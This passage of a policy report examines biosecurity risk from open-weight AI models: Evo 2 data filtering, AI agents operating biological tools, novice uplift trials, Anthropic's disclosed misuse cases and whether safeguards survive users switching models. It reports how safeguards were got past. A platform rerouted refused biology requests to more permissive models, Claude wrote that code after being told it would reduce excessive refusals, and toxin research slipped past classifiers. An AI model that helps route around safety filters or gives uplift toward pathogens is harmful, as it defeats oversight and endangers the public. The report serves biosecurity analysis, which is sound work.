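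Outsiders can't tell how far the samples overlap. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, point out that the index doesn't name its 57 tools, and Epoch AI removes the information about safeguards from the public version of its database. Manlangit and colleagues used Epoch AI's data as a substitute for the hidden list and found that the data lacked at least one influential protein design tool. Neither survey shows that the eight open Red tools lack safeguards, though they may well. Both groups have good reason to withhold the details, since a public list of capable, unprotected tools could help an attacker.

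### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute took more precautions with Evo 2 than most developers of open biological models. It left viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, which came to about nine trillion letters of DNA without them. It also assessed the model's risks and tested it for dangerous abilities.

The exclusion did not cover viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists have since used Evo 2 and its predecessor to generate complete genomes for such viruses, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory, according to Chan and colleagues. These viruses don't infect people, but the experiment showed that a genomic model can help design a working virus.

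A group from Scale AI, Princeton, SecureBio and other organisations tested whether the exclusion worked. Their evaluation, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and a virus's ability to cause disease. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that Evo 2 could still provide some of the information that the exclusion was meant to withhold.

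The predictions were poor. For the effects of mutations, their correlation with the real values was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Wei and colleagues consider this far too low for reliable malicious use.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers only Evo 2, and its main results are for a version with 7 billion parameters, while the largest has 40 billion. Wei and colleagues also had data on the ability to cause disease for only one type of virus. They argue that developers shouldn't rely on filtering as their sole defence, not that it is useless. Filtering held up better in O'Brien and colleagues' language models, though the two experiments measured very different abilities.

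Evo 2's limited usefulness to an attacker may be due as much to the weakness of current genomic models as to the data left out of its training. If so, a more accurate successor trained without the same data could be considerably more dangerous, and its developers would need to repeat the tests.

Safeguards in biological models also have to survive ordinary scientific use. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 count were adapted versions of an existing model, and 58 of them were built on one family of protein models, ESM-2. Scientists routinely retrain these models on their own data, so developers can't assume that only attackers will modify them.

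### Language models that operate biological tools

Using biological models has usually required training in both biology and computing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a user has to choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs, run it through typed commands, interpret the technical output and often pass the results to another tool.

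An AI agent, a language model that can plan and operate other software, can help with all of this. The user describes a goal in plain language, and the agent translates it into the inputs the tool needs and explains the output. The agent can increase the risk without making any scientific advance, by letting more people use existing tools.

The brief also considers people who already have expertise. An agent could combine several design tools for them and reduce the trial and error of improving a biological design.

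Agents can already do parts of this work. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests by RAND in June 2026 in which agents selected and operated several biological tools for initial tasks. Chan and colleagues report that every agent tested did better than the median human expert on ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biology tasks. In three laboratory experiments, programs written by an OpenAI model correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. Junior researchers have completed gene-editing experiments with help from CRISPR-GPT, a system of agents that plans the work and designs some of the components.

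These successes involved defined tasks, but the agents in SecureBio's tests were less consistent over longer projects. The gene-editing researchers also had some training and a working laboratory. Much of the Forum's brief is about what agents "may" do, and the Forum calls its findings preliminary.

Open-weight language models can nevertheless act as agents that use open biological tools. When the agent is a closed model, its developer can monitor which tools it uses and stop a suspicious project. The Forum recommends monitoring designed for agents, because warning signs may be spread across commands, code and data instead of appearing in one answer. The developer can't monitor an open-weight model running on a private computer, and the biological tool probably has no safeguards either.

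Safeguards in the tools alone are unlikely to solve this. The brief cites RAND experiments from July 2026 suggesting that agents may get around safeguards in individual tools. It recommends coordinated protections in the language model, the software that runs it and the biological tool, along with checks on synthetic DNA orders. An open-weight developer can't enforce the first two after release, which makes the checks on DNA orders more important.

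The Forum represents companies that sell closed models, so it has an interest in presenting monitored services as safer. But its brief also implies that those companies' own products can make biological tools easier to misuse, a conclusion that goes against its members' interests.

### The case for keeping the tools open

Several steps separate a biological design from a weapon. Chan and colleagues distinguish predicting what a sequence does, improving an existing one, designing a protein, generating a whole genome, building a living organism from it and giving that organism hazardous properties. Success at one stage doesn't imply success at the next. As of September 2026, they knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that scientists then confirmed in the laboratory.

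Predictions also fail, especially for large designs. DNA generated by Evo 2 doesn't adequately reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes, and the working bacterial viruses stayed close to known ones. Smaller designs can be much more reliable. Chan and colleagues report that 97% of the antimicrobial peptides (short protein-like molecules) generated with the EDEN family of models were active in experiments. Laboratory failures therefore weaken the case for fearing AI-designed organisms more than the case for concern about biological tools in general.

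*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. It recommended paying particular attention to models built for biology, and studying the whole process, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, instead of judging the risk from a model's abilities alone. The review predates Evo 2 and the recent tests of agents, so its assessment of capabilities is out of date, but physical work remains necessary.

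Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on biological safeguards, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). But she was more concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about those from drug companies, which already restrict access.

Openness has clear medical benefits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Some of the Red tools in the Global Risk Index raise concern because they make the same kind of prediction. Restricting them could slow vaccine research and would particularly hurt university groups that can't afford to build their own models.

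About half of the advanced tools assessed in the index needed no immediate action, so its findings do not support restricting the whole field. Developers can also limit what they release without withholding everything. EvolutionaryScale published an open-weight version of its protein model ESM3 after removing certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data. BioRiskEval gives reason to doubt how long such an exclusion would last, but scientists working on most other proteins would lose little.

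## Trials of what AI help does for people

Open-weight language models and biological tools make an attack more likely only if they let people do things they otherwise couldn't. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, which compare how well one group does with AI and a control group does without it. The control group usually has ordinary internet access.

In most of these trials, participants write plans or answer questions. Laboratory trials are rarer because they need equipment, safety training and weeks of each participant's time.

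### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* According to METR's 2026 post on the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by the time of the trial. Nobody knew whether novices could use such answers to get results in the lab.

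Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Both groups had the same well-equipped laboratory and the same five tasks, all with harmless materials. Three core tasks resembled the main steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received no protocols and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

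Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because far fewer people completed the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. They calculate that, at the completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

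After seeing these results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that a novice with AI would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

The 1.4 estimate is consistent with the slightly lower completion rate in the AI group. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The later estimate also includes partial successes, such as someone who completed two tasks and failed the third. Both intervals include no effect as well as a 1.4-fold gain. The completion rate is the more trustworthy test because Hong and colleagues chose it in advance, but the later estimate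 uses much more of the data.

A 1.4-fold gain on each task could in principle multiply over a long project. There is no sign of this in the results, since the model's estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was 1.3-fold.

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance.

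The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording success at several points like this, because a single pass-or-fail result hides how AI changes people's work. In the paper's pilot, five of the ten novices had AI. The results favoured those with AI, but ten people were too few to establish a difference.

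### Why the models helped so little

One possible reason is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing or watching. Both groups in the Hong trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them.

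On the DNA assembly task, the models also often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for predicting the effect of newer models, which can give more accurate advice but can't give a novice manual skill. The paper's chart shows that advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026, but nobody has yet shown that novices with the better advice succeed more often.

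The trial could have understated how useful AI was, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have changed much.

Participants in a control group may use AI secretly or encounter it in search results, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting this kind of test, lists both problems. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they provided, and only four people in the internet group admitted to occasional use. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions.

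The trial was also easier than a real project. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of carrying one product from start to finish. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, but this doesn't mean that one novice in 15 could make a virus alone.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

AI made a much larger difference when novices didn't have to do laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" than those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

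The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of correct answers. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. This is a large gain, but people with AI still got most answers wrong.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores available. The comparison favors the novices because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had an hour and a half on the virology test.

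The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the models scored 49.2% by themselves, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. Many novices therefore either failed to get the models' best answers or replaced good answers with worse ones of their own.

The sample was also smaller than it looks. Ten people without science or engineering degrees answered the questions from six of the benchmarks, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, typically completed one longer task each. A few participants found some questions from two public benchmarks online.

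AI made no significant difference on the most demanding task, a multi-step exercise in designing a virus. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it.

Refusals may also have affected the results. When the researchers gave the same exercise to four leading models, two refused most or all of it. Participants using those models may have been refused too, although they could try others. If so, a model that didn't refuse might have helped them more with the kind of task that safeguards are meant to block.

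Zhang and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion about safeguards from the finding that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. This figure is weak evidence about how well safeguards stop dangerous requests. It comes from an automated analysis of participants' written responses, and many of the benchmark questions concerned ordinary laboratory skills that there was no reason to block. The same analysis labelled 22.1% of the control group as having met a refusal from an AI model, although that group had no access to one.

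Chan and colleagues compare this study with the Hong trial and suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two trials support this interpretation, since they used many of the same models. They don't establish how much of the difference comes from tacit knowledge, because the tasks differed in other ways besides whether people did them by hand.

### Trials in which people write plans

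Some trials test planning. Participants describe how they would carry out a biological attack, and experts grade the plan. Early trials found little effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) collects the results of earlier studies. In a randomised exercise that RAND published in 2024, 15 small teams did no better with language models and the web than with the web alone. That same year, Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts using Claude 3.

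Later models did better. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, this contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. But a plan with a higher score wouldn't necessarily work, and graders can't check its practical details without a laboratory.

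A newer trial included an open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American AI developer Reflection, compares an early version of Beam with Moonshot's Kimi K3 to see whether Beam would add to the risk that Kimi K3 already posed. Novices used the models to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to succeed.

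Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, though it acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but measuring the uplift from either requires a group without AI. A small trial can also easily miss a real effect. The outlier matters too, because an attack requires only one unusually successful person.

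### What the results imply for open-weight models

The three 2026 trials gave participants very different access to AI.

| Trial | Models | Open-weight models | Safeguards | Switching between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others; GPT-5 from August 2025 | None | Safety classifiers off | Allowed at any time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and others | None among those named | On | Allowed at any time |
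| Reflection | An early version of Beam, and Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | Unclear | Unclear |

The Hong trial ended in August 2025. By December 2026, its newest models were about 16 months old, about twice the longest current estimate of the capability lag. Anyone can therefore probably download a model that would help a novice about as much as the models in the trial did. This is an inference, because no one has repeated the trial with open-weight models, and it depends on four assumptions:

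- Open-weight models catch up in biology at something like the rate they do in general ability. Sixteen months leaves some room for biology to be slower, but no published series of tests has measured the lag.
- A novice can get as much from a downloaded model as from a commercial product. Participants in the Hong trial could upload photographs of their work, and Zhang's participants used a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports for more than a third of their tasks with AI. An open-weight model would need similar software around it.
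- The open-weight model answers at least as freely. This is likely, since Hong and colleagues had already switched off the classifiers that a downloaded model would lack. Refusal training may have remained in both cases.
- Users are about as skilled as the participants. People who have spent another year using chatbots may get more out of the same model.

If these assumptions hold, the trials suggest that an open-weight model of mid-2025 quality gives novices a large advantage on computer-based biology tasks and a small or uncertain one in the laboratory. The best open-weight models are probably stronger now, so the trials don't set an upper limit on how much such models help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because newer systems connect models to specialised biological tools.

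The trials provide less evidence about what safeguards prevent. To measure the effect of leaving a model unprotected, researchers would need to compare people using it with people using an equally capable model with safeguards on, and with people using no AI. Hong and colleagues used models without classifiers, while Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place, but their tasks were too different for the gap between their results to measure the effect of safeguards.

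Anthropic's 2024 trial came closer to testing the effect of safeguards, because it used both the ordinary version of Claude 3 and one trained only to be helpful. But if Claude 3 gave experts no measurable help, safeguards had little to prevent. The same comparison with a current model would be much more informative.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Reflection reported in November that its trials were at an early stage. This leaves unanswered the most important question about recent open-weight models, which is whether their better advice lets more novices finish the work or novices still fail at the same physical steps.

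There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of AI help for experts. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give people with relevant expertise more speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than wholly new skills, while experts in neighbouring fields might use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Planning trials give this some support. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet on plans for a catastrophic scenario, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

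Many experts would complete the tasks in the Hong trial without AI, so a laboratory trial with experts would show little if it measured only whether they succeeded. Researchers could instead record how long the work took, how many attempts failed, and whether AI let someone trained in one field complete work that normally requires training in another.

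## Recorded misuse and the limits of what can be seen

Uplift trials cannot show how many people try to misuse AI of their own accord, or which models they choose. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which can examine much of what its users ask Claude to do. Nobody has comparable access to what people ask of models they run on their own machines.

### Anthropic's five cases

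On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company's threat report for that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes five cases and says that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence before.

| Research | Help from Claude | What the biology filters did |
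|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Editing of research documents | Blocked a grant application, but not the later editing |
| Adapting a bird virus to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| How a family of viruses evades immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
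| A catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Building the catalogue and the software | Let most of it through |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national research programme | Design work and progress reports | Let most of it through |

The case of the mosquito-borne virus began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

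The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

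The filters were more effective in the bird-virus case. They limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited uplift, mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. That is plausible for such weak models, but Anthropic was judging the harm done by its own product.

The toxin projects got past the classifier because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds. Both researchers described largely medical aims, though one asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from unsupported regions. All five cases involved worrying research by people with training, and none is a known attempt at an attack.

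### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic did not disclose the countries, institutions, or specific agents and techniques involved. It explained that the people were working scientists, that it was not claiming they intended harm, and that naming them could expose them to harm.

Some of the news coverage blurred these limits. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, referred to "several potential plots", though it also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic had cautioned that capability tests cannot show that anyone would use a model to develop a weapon, and it published the five cases partly to fill that gap. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* applied that caveat to the cases instead of the tests.

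Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether the projects were as dangerous as Anthropic suggests. *Propaganda or Science*, an older essay on open models and bioterrorism, made a similar complaint about earlier claims by Anthropic, which rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. The 2026 report gives much more detail, but the conversations remain private. Anthropic also runs a programme for trusted users, so it has an interest in its main conclusion that such programmes are the safest way to offer advanced biological abilities. But the company also volunteered that Claude had helped a developer route requests around Claude's own refusals, which reflects badly on its product.

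### What leaves a record

Anthropic could investigate these cases because it can link a request on its servers to an account, a payment or other accounts that behave the same way. Developers get no such records when people run downloaded models, so no company could write a report like Anthropic's about private use of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. CFG, a European think tank, supports openness where developers can manage the risks, but its *Beyond the binary* warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse.

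Anthropic came across a few local models, though not in its biology cases. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to write software for a national surveillance platform, but the finished platform ran on local models, so closing the account did not affect it. A military researcher in China ran a private model alongside Claude while building software for electronic warfare. Anthropic learned of these models only because their users also used Claude.

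Providers of closed services can't see all use of their models either. The platform in the mosquito-borne virus case reached Claude partly through a zero-data-retention service, in which the provider does not store users' conversations. Anthropic learned about the platform largely because the platform's developer also used ordinary accounts. The lapse in Anthropic's filtering of contractors' conversations also limited what it could see, and affected around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

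The best partial source on misuse of open-weight models is the companies that host them, which could search users' conversations for signs of it. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of feeding users' conversations with their own models into Claude to collect training data. If that is right, these companies keep the kind of records that Anthropic used for its own report. But they may have little reason to publish what they find, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* (2026) reports that the law does not require AI companies to alert the authorities to such queries.

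Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve a whole laboratory and another may never be run. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions altered to stop refusing requests. Altered models are therefore easy to find, but the count doesn't show who uses them or for what.

Police and court records can capture private use if investigators seize a computer on which the software saved its conversations. But the police first need another reason to suspect the owner, and someone then has to look for a language model among the files. These records will therefore miss projects that fail unnoticed or never get beyond planning.

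### The search for an open-weight case

Neither Anthropic's report nor CBS News' article on open-weight models describes a confirmed case of one aiding biological misuse. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous information, including about biological weapons, but this was a researcher's demonstration. A real case could still be recorded in an overlooked court file.

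The closest case is the platform that rerouted requests Claude had refused. Its users were pursuing dangerous research, and some of their requests went to more permissive models. This shows that people switch models after a refusal, but Anthropic does not name the other models or say whether any had open weights.

### The Las Vegas laboratory

Advocates of tighter controls sometimes cite a police raid on a house in Las Vegas. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on American policy towards open-weight models, uses the raid to argue that materials for biological weapons are already circulating in the United States and that AI is removing the remaining obstacle, a lack of expertise. The essay does not claim that anyone at the house used AI.

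Police and the FBI, following links to Jia Bei Zhu, searched two houses on 31 January and 1 February 2026. Zhu's company had occupied a warehouse in Reedley, California. A code enforcement officer had found that site after noticing a smell and seeing a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026). The building held about 1,000 mice and refrigerated vials labelled with the names of dangerous diseases.

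In Las Vegas, FBI tests found mostly components for medical test kits, along with vaccine components and older flu samples. Genetic sequencing showed that the flu samples were not new or engineered, according to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*. SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by the counter-terrorism centre for southern Nevada, records that the FBI had tested only 15 of the 1,266 samples it recovered, with more tests to follow.

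According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California (*Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*), federal agencies concluded that the mice, pathogens and toxins at Zhu's earlier site in Fresno were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID tests and posed no risk to people. The Los Angeles Times reports that nobody ever tested the vials found in Reedley, which makes that conclusion less reassuring.

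A jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts for selling more than a million fraudulent COVID tests and lying to a regulator. The headline of KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) is misleading, because none of the counts was for running a laboratory. KMJ reported in late October that the court would consider a motion for a new trial on 16 November and had scheduled sentencing for 14 December. Federal prosecutors charged the Las Vegas property manager with illegally possessing a gun and later dropped the case, according to *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* from MCAC, Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre.

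The FBI's statement, the prosecutors' account and the Nevada presentation do not mention AI. The dates also make it unlikely that a chatbot played much part. Prosecutors say the fraud began in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and someone moved the materials to the Las Vegas house in late 2023.

The raid is better evidence of weak laboratory oversight, and Howell (2026) treats it that way in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*. According to The Counterfactual, the authorities had known about possible links to Las Vegas since 2023 but found the second site only after a separate tip three years later. If refrigerators full of samples can go unnoticed for that long, so can a conversation on a private computer.

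### Is misuse rare or invisible?

The lack of confirmed cases may mean that hardly anyone uses open-weight models for biological misuse. This would fit the laboratory trial in which novices gained little from AI, and the view of Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford. *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, enikos.gr's Greek account of a New York Times article, reports that Endy told the newspaper that models such as Claude have so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk. But many people could be trying to misuse models even if the models add little to the overall danger, so neither the trial nor Endy's view shows how often people try.

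Misuse may also happen without anyone noticing. How much the silence proves depends on the chance that a project would become known. If *n* projects exist and each has an independent chance *d* of discovery, the probability that all of them stay hidden is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

If ten projects each had a 1% chance of being discovered, all ten would stay hidden about 90% of the time. At 50% each, that would happen only about once in a thousand times. Nobody has measured the chance of discovery for private use of open-weight models. It is probably low for planning and higher for laboratory work, which requires supplies and space and sometimes produces a smell. The lack of reported projects is therefore fairly good evidence against a large number of advanced projects, but weak evidence about how many people are asking questions.

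To tell whether misuse is rare or has gone unseen, investigators need cases that come to light regardless of which model the person used. Police could routinely check seized computers for local models in cases involving pathogens or toxins, and publish how often they find relevant conversations. These checks should turn up examples if misuse has gone unseen, and keep finding nothing if it is rare.

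Orders for synthetic DNA are another possible source of evidence, because a customer has to place one whichever model gave the advice. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a digest of biosecurity news, notes that the United States has imposed new rules on such orders. A suspicious order would not show what software the customer had used, so investigators would still need the customer's computer or AI companies' records. Tracing the source of an attack has the same limitation and comes too late to prevent it. The digest also cites a biodefence commission's warning that the United States is not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next biological attack.

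### Who appears in a company's count

A company's own figures are not enough to estimate the total number of dangerous projects, because they include only people who chose its service. Suppose a company finds ten such projects, which is half of those on its service. It would report the same ten whether half of all such projects use its service, which makes 40 in total, or only one in 100 does, which makes 2,000.

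Anthropic chose its five cases as some of the most notable and novel activity it had found, and doesn't present them as a count. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because that search started from institutions, it could not measure how many individuals were acting alone. It also could not include researchers at the same institutions who used only local models.

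People who stay on a monitored service are also unlikely to be typical. Some see nothing wrong with their research, some are careless, and others want the best model badly enough to risk discovery. Anthropic's cases include several scientists who went to considerable trouble to use Claude covertly, so in mid-2026 at least some users still thought a closed model was worth the effort. Someone who cared more about secrecy than quality had good reason to download a model instead, and would not appear in the report.

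Better filters can distort the figures further. Once the covert platform began sending sensitive requests elsewhere, Anthropic could expect to see fewer of them, even though the research continued. If the company reports fewer biology cases next year, the reason may be that fewer people are attempting this work or that more of them are using another model.

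## Whether protecting only the leading models still reduces risk

A biology filter on ChatGPT or Claude prevents harm only if the person it stops does not get the same help elsewhere. Open-weight models now answer many of the questions these filters block, so some people doubt that the filters still achieve much. SecureBio raised this doubt when it published its BioTIER results.

### The futility argument

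The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who want to misuse AI can find a capable model without safeguards.
2. That model is good enough for their purpose.
3. When a protected model refuses to help, they will switch to the unprotected one.
4. Safeguards on the leading models therefore change nothing.

The conclusion follows only if the premises hold for nearly everyone who might cause harm. If they hold for only some people and purposes, safeguards on the leading models still prevent some harm, though less than their developers hope.

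Unprotected models are easy to find. Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models, and GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks even without alteration. Lack of skill is not much of an obstacle either, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. The framework divides potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. The last two groups can publish altered copies for everyone else to use.

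Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A novice could use a large model through a hosting company, but the host can filter and record the conversation. A smaller model on a private computer avoids both but gives worse advice. This obstacle will shrink as small models improve.

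Whether an open-weight model is good enough depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to make a known weapon needs a certain level of help, and once an open-weight model provides it, a better closed model makes no difference. Some test scores suggest that open-weight models are close behind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best open-weight and closed models both came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues instead report that the version of gpt-oss-120b trained for misuse scored about a point above the closed model, so the difference is negligible either way.

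Models with similar scores can still differ greatly in usefulness, because a long project gives errors many chances to matter. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a single wrong answer ruins it. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step would get someone through all 20 about 36% of the time, while a model that is right 90% of the time would do so only about 12% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller because people can notice a mistake and try again, but novices are the least likely to notice. For an expert who needs help at or beyond the frontier, a model that trails by several months may be of no use.

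Evidence on whether users switch models after a refusal is limited and mixed. In Anthropic's cases, the covert platform rerouted sensitive requests to more permissive models, which supports the argument that protecting only the leading models is futile. But the bird-virus researcher stayed with Claude and used its weaker versions. These were scientists with projects to finish, and someone planning an attack may behave differently. A determined attacker has more reason to keep looking, while an impulsive one may give up after a refusal or worry that someone has noticed.

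Timing is another problem with the argument. A dangerous ability will usually appear in a leading model before any unprotected model has it. If Anthropic and OpenAI removed their filters because older abilities were already available elsewhere, they would also release each new ability without protection. A more careful version of the argument is that they should remove the filters only for help that open-weight models already give. This version is harder to dismiss, but a developer would need good biology tests of open-weight models to know what help they already give, and few such tests are public.

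The futility argument also assumes that other companies will not change their conduct. CFG observes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. This could equally justify extending safeguards to the first company or dropping them at the second.

### How much protection survives switching

A simple model shows how much the safeguards achieve when the premises are only partly true. It has three inputs:

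- *e* is the share of misuse of the leading model that its safeguards block.
- *s* is the share of blocked users who switch to an open-weight model.
- *r* is the open-weight model's uplift divided by the leading model's.

Let the risk that the leading model would add without safeguards equal 1. With safeguards, the users who get past them still contribute 1 − e. Blocked users who switch contribute e·s·r, because the open-weight model gives them only a fraction r of the help. Subtracting both from 1 gives the share of added risk that the safeguards remove:

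1 − (1 − e) − e·s·r = e(1 − s·r)

Suppose the safeguards block 90% of misuse and 80% of blocked users switch to an open-weight model. If that model gives a quarter as much uplift as the leading one, the safeguards remove 72% of the added risk. If it gives 90% as much, they remove about 25%. The futility argument assumes that everyone switches and that the open-weight model is just as useful, in which case the safeguards remove none of the added risk.

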